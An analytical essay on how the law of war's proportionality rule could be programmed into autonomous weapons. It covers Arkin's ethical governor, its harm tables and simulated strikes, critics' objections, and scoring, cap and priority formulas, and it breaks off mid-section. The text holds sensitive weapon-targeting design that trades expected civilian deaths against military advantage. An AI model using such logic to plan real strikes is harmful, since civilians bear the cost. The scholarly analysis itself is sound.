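# Encoding proportionality in autonomous weapons: utility functions, preset limits and learned weightings

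## What does the proportionality rule require, and what would it mean to program it?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, allows attackers to aim only at enemy fighters and at objects that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action. Attacks on these lawful targets often harm civilians too, because depots, bridges and troops may be close to people who take no part in the fighting. The law permits some of this harm, but its proportionality rule bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian harm means the death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects.

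An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so either someone has weighed harm against advantage beforehand or the weapon's software contains some version of the proportionality rule. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, reports that critics often count proportionality among the hardest principles for these weapons to satisfy.

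### The text and the standard

The written rule dates from 1977, when states adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) classes an attack as indiscriminate if its expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if they expect excessive harm, and the attacker must cancel or suspend it if it later becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. A single check at launch is therefore not enough if the facts change before impact. The rule also applies beyond the states that joined the Protocol, because state practice has made it customary law in both international and non-international conflicts, as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude in a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

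The rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipated", so an attack is judged by the forecast the attacker could reasonably have made at the time. A commander who forecast carefully has not broken the rule if the forecast turns out to be wrong. In *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, the 2003 trial judgment against General Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An attacker who expected such casualties has broken the rule even if, by luck, nobody was killed.

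A committee that advised the ICTY prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia proposed that a "reasonable military commander" should be the standard for judging what is "excessive". Its 2000 report, which is advice and not a court judgment, gave two easy cases: a refugee camp may not be bombed if its only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby does not make an ammunition dump immune from attack. The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values to civilian injury and military advantage. It also doubted that commanders with different doctrines and national histories would always agree in close cases.

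The committee also listed the questions that remain unsettled once one decides to apply the rule: what relative values to give harm and advantage, what to include in the totals, over what time and area to measure them, and how much danger a commander must expose his own forces to in order to spare civilians. A person can reach a decision without answering these questions in general terms, but software that weighs harm against advantage has to contain some answer to each, even if only as a default that nobody discussed.

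There is also more than one threshold to choose from. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall advantage, a looser wording than the Protocol's. Software written to keep its users from being prosecuted under the Statute could thus permit attacks that the Protocol forbids. Authorities also differ on doubtful cases. Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a 2016 expert meeting, cites the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, according to which the interests of the civilian population should prevail where there is reason for hesitation. Zając describes the law as more permissive in practice. He cites the legal philosopher Adil Haque, who reads the law as allowing an attack in cases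 of doubt but argues that ethically soldiers should hold back unless the attack is clearly proportionate. Programmers would have to decide what the machine does when its calculation comes out near the threshold.

### Two forecasts and a value judgment

Following the lawyer Daniele Amoroso, Zając divides the proportionality judgment into three parts: estimating civilian harm, assessing military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. The first two are forecasts, which later events can prove right or wrong, while the third is a value judgment.

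A collateral damage estimate forecasts the civilian harm from a given weapon, target, place and time. Zając gives the example of predicting whether a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on a bridge will cause an inhabited building nearby to collapse. This is largely physics, and military staffs already use software for it. He notes that even authors sceptical of autonomous weapons accept that a machine could do the basic version well. Indirect harm is more difficult to estimate. If the bomb also damages a power station, people may die in the following days because they cannot call an ambulance. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, counts all such harm that is reasonably foreseeable, however distant in time or place, provided that the attack causes it. Zając agrees that these deaths count, and suggests loading the weapon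 with a database of essential infrastructure and restrictions on striking near it. That would help to keep the weapon away from the power station, but it would not predict how many patients would die, which depends on backup generators, the season and the speed of repairs.

Military advantage is also a forecast, but it depends on what the attacker is trying to do. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Zając quotes, confines it to gaining ground and to destroying or weakening enemy forces. The advantage of destroying the same object can vary widely. One tank may matter little in a long front, but a great deal if it blocks the road that the commander has chosen for a major offensive. If the commander had chosen another road, destroying the same tank would bring less advantage. A sensor that identifies the tank correctly therefore provides only part of the information the assessment needs. Some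 lawyers conclude that advantage depends on the attacking commander's state of mind. Zając objects that a commander can be wrong about the advantage, and would apply the standard of a reasonable commander instead.

Several states insist on measuring the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this within limits. In its example, an attacker sends a group of loitering weapons, which wait in the air for a target to appear, against enemy radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system. The attacker may count each strike's contribution to that assault as part of the strike's advantage. If the strikes are not related in this way, each must be judged on its own advantage. Software that assigns a value to a radar would therefore need information on whether the wider assault is still going ahead.

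Even if both forecasts are sound, somebody still has to decide whether the harm is too much, and further measurement of the blast or the battle can't settle that. Zając retells a case from the military lawyer Gary Solis in which an American captain was under fire with two men wounded. After other attempts to clear a building had failed, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and her child were inside, and killed them both. If the two soldiers would have died without evacuation, the philosopher Thomas Hurka would accept the strike, since he holds that a nation must weigh its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one, with some allowance for imprecision. Zając infers that the captain would not have been justified in firing if the house had held two mothers and four children, since that would set six lives against two. Someone who tolerated three civilian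 deaths for each soldier saved would have allowed that strike, given the same forecasts.

That case is unusually simple because there are lives on both sides. More often the two sides are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. For example, destroying a bridge might delay an armoured column by two days and kill four residents, and the law gives no rate for converting days of delay into lives. People can still judge extreme cases with confidence, as the refugee camp and the ammunition dump show. In the cases between, a reasonable person can know all the relevant quantities and still be unable to calculate the answer.

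### The duty to minimise harm

An attack can pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful. Article 57 separately requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack, to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Gisel's report makes clear that incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker has taken all feasible precautions and the harm is not expected to be excessive.

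Suppose a commander wants to destroy a fuel depot. Her staff expect a large bomb dropped by day to kill nine civilians and a smaller one dropped at night to kill one, with the same effect on the depot. Even if nine deaths would not be excessive, she must not strike by day if waiting for night is feasible. If the depot is of so little use to the enemy that even one death would be excessive, she must not carry out either strike.

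The two duties require different tests. Let H(a) be the civilian harm expected from an option a, and A(a) its anticipated advantage. Proportionality assesses each option on its own, and an option fails if H(a) is excessive in relation to A(a). Minimisation compares the feasible options and selects the one with the lowest H. A program that ran only the proportionality test would approve the daytime bomb. A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) argued that precautions come before the proportionality assessment, because a commander can properly determine what harm to expect only after applying them.

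Much of this comparison falls to the people who choose and launch the weapon. In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible, such as warning civilians or letting a human intervene before the strike. If a slower weapon under direct human control would achieve the same objective with less harm, the law may require the attacker to use it. An autonomous weapon can select its angle or time of attack in flight, but people must decide beforehand whether to launch it.

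### What autonomous weapons are and how armed forces use them

The ICRC and the United States Department of Defense define autonomous weapons in substantially the same way. After a human activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Such a weapon need not contain artificial intelligence. Landmines fit the definition, as do some loitering munitions and the close-in guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. A missile that steers itself towards a target picked by a human does not fit, because only its navigation is autonomous.

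According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against enemy missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. In most cases there are no civilians in the area or the user has taken measures to exclude them, and a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. Mines are the major exception, and they have a long record of civilian victims. Under the usual conditions the proportionality rule seldom requires a difficult judgment, since shooting down a missile over open sea, for example, poses little risk to civilians. But the ICRC sees these constraints loosening as militaries become more interested in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a wider range of targets and situations. The prospect of such weapons being used in towns makes encoding the rule a practical question, and it is part of why the ICRC wants a treaty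 to restrict them.

Decision-support software differs from an autonomous weapon in that it may rank possible targets or estimate the damage from a bomb, but a person then decides whether to attack a particular target. The same collateral damage program could be used in both. A staff officer can treat its estimate as one input, reject it or ask what it left out, whereas in an autonomous weapon the estimate can determine whether the strike happens.

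### Four ways to encode the rule

Proposals for writing proportionality into a weapon take several forms. A rule-checking component, such as the "ethical governor", tests each proposed use of force against coded rules and blocks any that they forbid. A scoring system gives each possible action a single number, such as the military advantage minus a factor times the civilian harm, and the weapon takes the action with the highest number. The factor is a weighting that sets how much civilian harm counts as equal to a given amount of military advantage. With a preset limit, a human decides beforehand the greatest civilian harm acceptable for a target or class of targets, and the weapon holds its fire when its estimate of the harm exceeds that limit. With a learned weighting, a machine-learning system infers from past cases how much harm commanders accepted for how much advantage. Designers can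 also combine these methods, for example by having a rule-checker enforce a preset limit or by using a learned weighting as the factor in a score.

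## How does an "ethical governor" decide whether a strike is permitted?

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published a prototype of an "ethical governor", a rule-checking component for armed robots. The US Army Research Office funded the work. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) ran the prototype on a simulated drone and published its pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-English, so a reader can follow how it evaluates a proposed strike from start to finish.

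The governor sits between the software that steers the robot and the hardware that releases its weapons. A separate program, the behavioural controller, proposes an action, and the governor either passes it on or prevents any lethal action. Arkin named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. For the tests, the team set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

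### From a proposed attack to permission to fire

The checks run only while people have authorised the robot to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and somebody has assumed responsibility. The program receives all three as external inputs.

When the controller proposes an attack, an evidence module turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into assertions, for example that the target is inside a designated "kill zone" or close to a medical facility. The governor compares these assertions with its constraints. Each constraint has a logical formula for the machine and a written description for people. Constraints from the law of war stay in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission. Constraints from the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may fire on a given mission, go into a short-term memory.

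The governor first checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies. If none applies, it permits the attack only if at least one obligation in the rules of engagement requires the robot to fire. Otherwise the robot holds its fire, even if the attack would be lawful. This is stricter than the law of war, which allows attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) defends the extra condition as an aid to accountability, because people must then define in advance what the robot is to attack.

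The last step is the proportionality search, in which the program looks for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of harm. In the 2009 pseudocode, this step leads straight to "Engage Target", with no branch for a search that finds nothing acceptable. According to the accompanying text, the governor blocks the attack in that case. A later paper by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, includes the missing branch.

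All of these checks depend on the evidence module's assertions. If a clinic were missing from the map and the sensors did not recognise it, the module would produce no assertion about a medical facility, and the prohibition that protects hospitals would not stop the strike.

### Certainty about the target

The perception system gives each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty λ. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold τ for each class, and an object is an eligible target only if λ reaches τ. If the threshold is 0.9, a vehicle that the system classes as hostile with certainty 0.85 is not eligible. The robot could then try to raise its certainty, for instance by flying closer.

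Once λ reaches τ, the published algorithm does not use λ again. The evidence module records that the target "is discriminated", and the later steps treat certainties of 0.91 and 0.99 alike. If the certainties are well calibrated, about one in ten of the vehicles that only just reach a threshold of 0.9 will have been misidentified. A higher threshold would reduce these mistakes, but the robot would let more real targets go. Arkin and his colleagues give no method for choosing the threshold. It covers only uncertainty about the target's identity, not about the number of civilians nearby.

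The design assumes that machines will become able to tell fighters from civilians accurately. In the later paper, Arkin and colleagues conceded that machines could not yet do this in most situations. They expected machines to eventually do it better than people because of faster processing, a wider range of sensors and data from many vantage points.

### The table of acceptable harm

To decide whether harm is acceptable, the program looks it up in a table. Each target has a level of military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and each possible strike falls into one of four levels of collateral damage: none, low, medium or high. The table sets the worst level of damage that the robot may cause for each level of necessity:

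| Level of necessity | Worst damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin and colleagues call these values "purely hypothetical". They do not state how many deaths separate low damage from medium. Levels 3 and 4 have the same limit, so the difference between them has no effect. At level 5 the table allows even the highest category of damage, and only the prohibitions restrain the robot.

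A component called the collateral damage estimator estimates the level of damage a strike would cause. It combines structural damage with casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly troops into a total called "carnage", with no stated rate for weighing damage to buildings against deaths. Since the legal rule counts only civilian harm, a total that includes enemy soldiers could block a lawful attack on a large force in open country. The worked example is closer to the law because it compares release positions by expected noncombatant casualties.

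### The funeral and the convoy

In one of the two simulated scenarios, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The scene is loosely based on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The soldiers are inside a kill zone and the drone has identified them with confidence, so the controller proposes an attack. But the evidence module also records that the target is close to a cultural landmark. This triggers a prohibition, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason without running the proportionality search.

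The prohibition behind this result covers many more cases in code than in its written description. The description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula forbids attacks on any identified target near such property. This error makes the system more cautious, but a similar one could as easily make a rule too narrow.

In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a regional hospital to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, which are 500-pound guided weapons. The authors assigned hypothetical figures to these weapons and to a chain gun, which the drone does not carry here:

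| Weapon | Effectiveness against 2–4 vehicles | Structural damage radius | Combatant damage radius | Noncombatant damage radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 0.5 ft | 1 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 10 ft | 20 ft |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 500 ft | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft |

No prohibition blocks an attack on the convoy itself, and one of the obligations is that "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The program therefore begins its search with the GBU-12. It rejects release positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects medical facilities. It also rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great given the target's military necessity. It then finds a position from which the bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the strike.

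Neither the hospital nor the apartment building is damaged, but at necessity level 5 the table would still protect the hospital and no longer protect the apartment building. The hospital rule depends on what the blast would damage, while the cemetery rule depends on how close the target is. The drone therefore cannot fire on soldiers near a cemetery, but it can fire on vehicles near a hospital full of patients if the blast would not damage the hospital.

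The authors set necessity at level 2 when they introduce the scenarios but call it "moderate" (level 3) when they work through the convoy. The difference doesn't affect the result if the deaths in the taxi count as low damage, which both levels allow. But changing the level in the mission file from 2 to 3 would make a strike with medium damage permissible instead of forbidden.

The casualty count may also leave out people in nearby buildings. An apartment building 800 feet from the impact would escape structural damage, but its residents would be within the 2,000-foot radius in which the bomb harms noncombatants. The authors mention only the taxi's occupants as possible deaths. Either the buildings were more than 2,000 feet away or the estimator treated people as safe inside an undamaged building.

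### The weaker weapon that the program never tests

For each weapon, the program checks the release positions that would neutralise the target, discards those that break a prohibition and keeps the one that would cause the least carnage. If the table allows that much carnage, the program returns the weapon and position and stops. If not, or if every position breaks a prohibition, it tries a less effective weapon.

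In the convoy scenario, the program never calculated the effects of a Hellfire strike. With a noncombatant radius of 20 feet, a Hellfire aimed at the convoy might well have spared the taxi. But its effectiveness was 20% against the bomb's 90%, and the duty to minimise harm does not require an attacker to give up a likely success for a likely failure, so the bomb may be defensible on these figures. Four missiles together would have about a 59% chance of success if each succeeded or failed independently, but the pseudocode compares only single weapons.

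The fault is clearer with other figures. Suppose weapon A has a 90% chance of destroying the target and would kill three civilians, while weapon B has an 88% chance and would kill nobody. The target is at necessity level 3, and three deaths count as medium damage. The program tests A first, finds the harm permissible and returns A without testing B, although a commander who had both weapons would struggle to justify A under Article 57.

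This duty still applies when a strike must be decided quickly in flight. Gillard (2018), in a paper for the research institute Chatham House, notes that the duty to take all feasible precautions covers attacks in the heat of battle as well as those planned well in advance, though what is feasible varies. Software that has just compared many release positions for one weapon can usually compare them for another.

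The ordering also falls short of the designers' own standard. They adopt the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "principle of double intention", which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible rather than just tolerate them as a side effect. They describe the search as maximising the chance of success while minimising collateral damage, but the option most likely to succeed is often not the one with the least collateral damage, and the pseudocode puts effectiveness first.

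The program could easily be reordered to calculate the harm from every permitted combination of weapon and position, keep those with a sufficient chance of success, choose the least harmful and only then consult the table. Somebody would still have to decide what chance is sufficient. That decision is easy when saving three lives lowers the chance of success by two percentage points, but not when it lowers it by thirty. The search also doesn't include the option of waiting for the taxi to drive away, although delay is sometimes the most effective precaution.

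### Who sets the levels?

The governor does not work out how important a target is. In the scenarios, the authors set a low level of importance for the whole mission area because no high-priority targets were known to be there. In a real mission, somebody would need to set the level for each target or class of targets, and the right level can change with the commander's plan. If the plan changes during the flight and nobody updates the level, the governor will evaluate the strike using an outdated one.

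Someone must also fill in the table, and in doing so judges how much harm is "excessive". The machine then only looks up the limit.

Wright (2012), in *'Excessive' ambiguity*, offers a similar matrix to lawyers who advise commanders on planned attacks. It has three levels for each side of the balance:

| Anticipated military advantage | Marginal civilian harm | Moderate civilian harm | Substantial civilian harm |
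|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Proportionate (refrain in counter-insurgency) | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
| Moderate | Proportionate | Proportionate (refrain in counter-insurgency) | Excessive |
| Substantial | Clearly proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate? (refrain in counter-insurgency) |

Unlike Arkin's team, Wright suggests numbers for the labels. Up to one expected civilian casualty could count as marginal, two to four as moderate, and five or more as substantial. He also describes a case in which 35 enemy soldiers with a tank and four light armoured vehicles block a bridge beside an apartment building. An air strike is likely to kill or seriously wound between four and nine residents. Under his sample bands, if the advantage of clearing the bridge is moderate, the strike is proportionate at four casualties but excessive at five or more.

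A lawyer who sees this can ask for better intelligence or argue about the boundary, but a governor has to put the strike in one column or the other. Wright expects commanders to apply the matrix in good faith and with common sense, and he holds that no bright-line rule is possible.

The two tables also differ where both necessity and harm are at their highest. Arkin's table allows the strike there, while Wright puts a question mark because the authorities are divided. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I says that incidental losses should never be extensive, but a Harvard commentary on air and missile warfare says that a high enough military advantage could justify extensive damage. Wright would settle the doubt in favour of civilians. At the other end of the scale, level 1, Arkin's table forbids any collateral damage, while Wright would accept a casualty.

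US counter-insurgency doctrine treats protecting the population as essential to winning, so in those wars Wright has commanders hold back whenever harm and advantage are at the same level. The legal rule is the same as in other wars, but his matrix entries differ, so a governor would also need the kind of war as an input. Wright keeps the choice of weapon out of the matrix. In his seven-step procedure, lawyers look for non-lethal alternatives and take all feasible precautions before they weigh harm against advantage. Arkin's program would have found weapon B if it had followed that order.

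### Restricting weapons after unexpected harm

A companion component, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot's weapons when a strike does more damage than the governor forecast. After each strike, the robot estimates the actual damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor increases a number that the designers call "guilt", though they say the robot feels nothing. As the number rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At a maximum value, it disables them all until an operator overrides it or people review the mission.

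Arkin and colleagues calculate the increase from four quantities: friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's necessity allowed, and structural damage beyond what it allowed. Each has a weight, and a scaling factor then reduces the total for more important missions. In their example an unmanned helicopter drops a GBU bomb after forecasting no civilian harm. The bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building, so the forecast was one level too low for both people and buildings. The mission is of medium necessity, with a scaling factor of 0.75, and no friendly troops are hurt:

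0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The helicopter can no longer use its GBU bombs and fires a Hellfire at its next target. That strike also kills more civilians than forecast. The number reaches its maximum of 100, and all weapons shut down.

The designers chose the weights arbitrarily and offer the scheme only as a proof of concept, but these weights penalise underestimates much more than the deaths themselves. Of the 77 points inside the brackets, the two deaths account for 2 and the underestimates for 75. If the governor had forecast ten deaths and its table had allowed them, those deaths would have added at most 7.5 points. A single friendly casualty has infinite weight and disables every weapon at once. The scaling factor is also hard to justify. It falls to 0.5 on a mission of high necessity, which reduces the same 77 points to 38.5. A more important target can justify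 more expected harm under the proportionality rule, but it does not make a faulty forecast more reliable.

The adaptor can only make the robot less destructive during a mission, which is a clear advantage, but it does not correct the forecast that went wrong. The designers planned a review stage that could add new prohibitions after a mission, but they had not built it.

### Responsibility and overrides

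Another companion component, the responsibility advisor, is used by the people who send the robot out. An operator logs in with a military identity number and the date of their last training, then selects a mission that a commander has approved. One at a time, the screen shows the robot's obligations to fire, in plain language and with related news cases. The operator must acknowledge each obligation, and then any prohibitions that have changed since their training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

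The design also lets people override the governor. Two authorised people must each send a valid code to make the robot fire against a prohibition, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can stop the robot from firing. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using the override that permits firing and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". Leaving it out would prevent people from using it to break the coded rules, but the robot could still follow those rules and fire on a school bus if it mistook the bus for a troop carrier.

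The override's logic is flawed because it reverses whatever the governor has decided, turning "fire" into "do not fire" or the reverse. If an operator's stop order is still in force when the governor itself decides "do not fire", the order would reverse that decision and permit firing. The two-key procedure should prevent this, but a separate stop signal that can only block firing would be safer.

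In the published test of the advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in only two scenarios, and the system displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Later experiments would have to test whether such advice makes operators follow the law more closely.

### Objections and replies

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that a conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. A steam engine's owner wants the governor to work, because a runaway engine wrecks the factory. An army that builds an ethical governor also wants to win, and it may lose a battle if the governor blocks a strike. "Impossible" seems too strong, since armies do sometimes accept rules and legal advice that prevent them from attacking some targets. But the conflict of interest is real, and it matters most for the table,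 where an army could raise a target to level 5 without changing any prohibition.

In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, Matthias added that the rules of engagement contradict each other. He pointed to rules for the Kosovo conflict, quoted in Arkin's book, which protected civilian objects but also made enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets. He read the second rule as covering civilian airliners. Arkin's design resolves this conflict because a prohibition always overrides an obligation, so the system would not attack an airliner that its sensors recognised. It is harder to answer Matthias's complaint that military officials write the rules in secret and that neither the public nor the enemy can inspect the code that is supposed to protect civilians.

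Matthias also values the human ability to refuse orders, and he recalls Germans who saved lives by doing so under the Third Reich. Arkin and his colleagues had already claimed in 2009 that a robot should refuse an unethical order. But unlike a soldier, who can object to the rules themselves, their robot would refuse only what its constraints forbid, and the state that gives the orders also writes those constraints.

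Other objections concern blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that somebody must be responsible for a possible war crime, and that it would be unjust to blame a commander who did not control what the robot did. Arkin and colleagues reply that the advisor makes responsibility explicit before the mission. The advisor does record who accepted what, but a signature does not settle Sparrow's doubt about whether blaming that person would be fair. In 2004 Matthias had raised the related problem that operators can no longer predict machines that learn. Arkin's team responded by keeping opaque machine learning out of the ethical components and requiring that operators see any change to the constraints before the next mission. This restriction does not extend to the perception system, which classifies objects as combatants or not.

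Arkin's best argument for the approach is that a robot need not defend itself. Frightened soldiers sometimes kill civilians to protect themselves, but designers can build a robot to sacrifice itself to spare a civilian. This would simplify the unsettled question of how much danger an attacker must accept to protect civilians, though only where no friendly troops are at risk.

### What the simulations tested

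The scenarios tested whether the program would apply its rules correctly to the facts it received, and it did so in both published cases. But each scenario begins after the drone has confidently identified the enemy, a step the authors admitted was mostly out of reach. The weapon figures and the table were hypothetical. The tests give no error rate for identifying targets or forecasting casualties, and no comparison with soldiers facing the same scenes, so they leave open Arkin's broader hypothesis that robots could ultimately behave more humanely in war than people do.

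The idea influenced robot ethics beyond weapons. Winfield (2019), in the editorial *Machine Ethics*, credits Arkin with the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor for robots, and Arkin's team thought the design would also suit robots in homes and hospitals. But twelve years after the prototype, Slocombe and Dennis (2021) still described a governor module as "a theoretical component of an AI system."

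## Should the rule be written as one score, a fixed limit or an order of priorities?

Arkin's table sets a separate limit on harm for each level of necessity, but a programmer could write the trade-off in other mathematical forms. This choice can change which target a weapon attacks, even when the forecasts are the same.

Suppose an autonomous weapon can carry out one of three attacks, all on lawful targets. Option A is an ammunition train standing in a town's station, B is a fuel depot on the edge of the town, and C is an uncrewed radar in open country. Military staff have rated the advantage of destroying each one on an invented scale and forecast the civilian deaths:

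| Option | Military advantage (M) | Expected civilian deaths (H) |
|---|---|---|
| A: train | 9 | 6 |
| B: depot | 6 | 2 |
| C: radar | 2 | 0 |

### Four forms applied to one choice

A weighted sum multiplies the harm by a weighting w and subtracts it from the advantage:

score = M − w × H

This is a scoring system, or scalar utility function, in which w is the amount of advantage that counts as equal to one death. At three different weightings the scores are:

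| Weighting | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | A |
| w = 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | B |
| w = 2.5 | −6 | 1 | 2 | C |

The choice switches from A to B at w = 0.75 and from B to C at w = 2. A programmer who enters 0.7 instead of 0.8 sends the weapon to the station rather than the depot, with four more expected deaths. The forecasts alone don't determine which attack is best, since each of the three is best at some weighting.

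A ratio test permits an attack if H / M is no greater than a fixed number p. The ratios are 0.67 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so a p of 0.5 rules out the train and permits the depot and the radar without choosing between them. This makes the test closer to the treaty than the weighted sum is, because the proportionality rule also excludes some attacks without ranking the rest. But as long as the advantage is above zero, H / M ≤ p is the same condition as M − (1/p) × H ≥ 0. A p of 0.5 is therefore a weighting of 2, and anyone who sets p also sets an exchange rate between deaths and advantage.

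With a cap, the weapon takes the option with the greatest advantage among those that stay within a limit on harm. If the cap is three deaths, it chooses the depot. The cap is a hard constraint, meaning that no amount of military advantage can override it, so the weapon would still choose the depot if the train were worth 900 instead of 9. But the weapon ignores differences in the number of deaths within the cap. If a larger bomb raised the advantage of the depot attack from 6 to 6.1 and the deaths from two to three, the weapon would use it. A single cap for all targets would also permit three deaths for a trivial gain. Limits therefore usually vary with the target, as in Arkin's table or the "price tag" that Zając proposes for each type of military hardware.

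Under lexical priority, a lower-ranked aim counts only between options that are equal on the higher-ranked one. If avoiding harm comes first, the weapon attacks the radar, because only that attack is expected to kill nobody. Holding fire would also kill nobody, but destroying the radar brings some advantage, which breaks the tie. If a shepherd sometimes crossed the field, raising the attack's expected deaths to 0.01, the weapon would hold its fire. Applied strictly, this ordering forbids almost every attack near civilians, which goes far beyond what the law requires. If advantage comes first, the weapon attacks the train, and expected deaths matter only when two attacks are equally useful.

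### What each form can express

A weighted sum cannot select some reasonable options. Suppose the depot's advantage were 4 instead of 6. It would still be a sensible compromise between the train and the radar, but no weighting would select it, because it beats the train only if w is above 1.25 and the radar only if w is below 1. A cap of three deaths would select it. Specialists in decisions with several objectives call such options "unsupported".

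Unlike a fixed cap, a score also allows more harm as the expected advantage rises. In the original example, a cap of three and a weighting of 1 both select the depot. If the train's advantage then rises from 9 to 20, its score at w = 1 becomes 14 and the weapon attacks the station. Under the cap, it still attacks the depot. The proportionality rule allows more harm for more advantage, so a fixed cap will sometimes block lawful attacks. But it also prevents an inflated estimate of advantage from justifying more deaths than the cap allows.

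Designers can try to imitate priorities with very large penalties. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a small humanoid robot with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Their software predicted the result of each planned action and gave it a large negative value if a human would come to harm, a smaller one if the robot would disobey an order, and the smallest if the robot would damage itself. Nallur calls the result extremely fragile, because a small change in the code, even a typing error, could reverse the robot's priorities. In the example of the three attacks, any weighting above 2 gives the same answer as strict priority for avoiding harm, but no single weighting does so for every possible choice. Even at w = 1,000, the weapon would select an attack with 0.001 more expected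 deaths if it offered more than one extra unit of advantage.

Hard constraints avoid this problem. Nallur notes that a system satisfying a constraint is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state. As with Arkin's governor, though, that certainty depends on correct inputs, and a weapon that miscounts the people in the station can still break a cap of three. Nallur also doubts that programmers could derive a constraint for proportionality, and concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to assess it.

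Engineers often train a machine-learning system under a constraint by raising the penalty on harm until the average harm no longer exceeds the limit. This controls only the average, so a weapon trained this way to a limit of three deaths per attack could kill nobody in nine attacks and thirty people in the tenth. Enforcing the limit on each attack requires a separate check of every proposed strike, like the one Arkin's governor performs.

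### A model that combines the forms

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, combine a ratio, minimum levels and an ordering in one design. They extract the legal tests from the procedure that NATO commanders use to choose targets. Their software lists the available decisions, each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and method of delivery. It removes those aimed at unlawful targets, predicts the results of the rest and evaluates each result.

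The model compares unlike outcomes by how far each satisfies certain "values", which are abstract standards such as military advantage or the well-being of civilians. It expresses this degree as a number, whereas many earlier models recorded only whether an action promoted or demoted a value. Military advantage combines narrower values, such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activity. The value for civilians covers their lives, health, possessions and infrastructure, and falls as the expected harm rises. The model has no fixed ranking between the two values.

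Since results are uncertain, the software multiplies each value's level in each possible result by the probability of that result, then adds the products. If destroying the ammunition train would be worth 12 and the attack has a 75% chance of success, the expected advantage is 0.75 × 12 = 9. The sum includes only results with a "reasonable chance" of happening, meaning a probability above a threshold that somebody has to set.

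The commander sets goals as minimum levels, such as an advantage of at least 3 and perhaps a minimum amount of ground gained. The software then applies these goals along with three formulas from the law of war.

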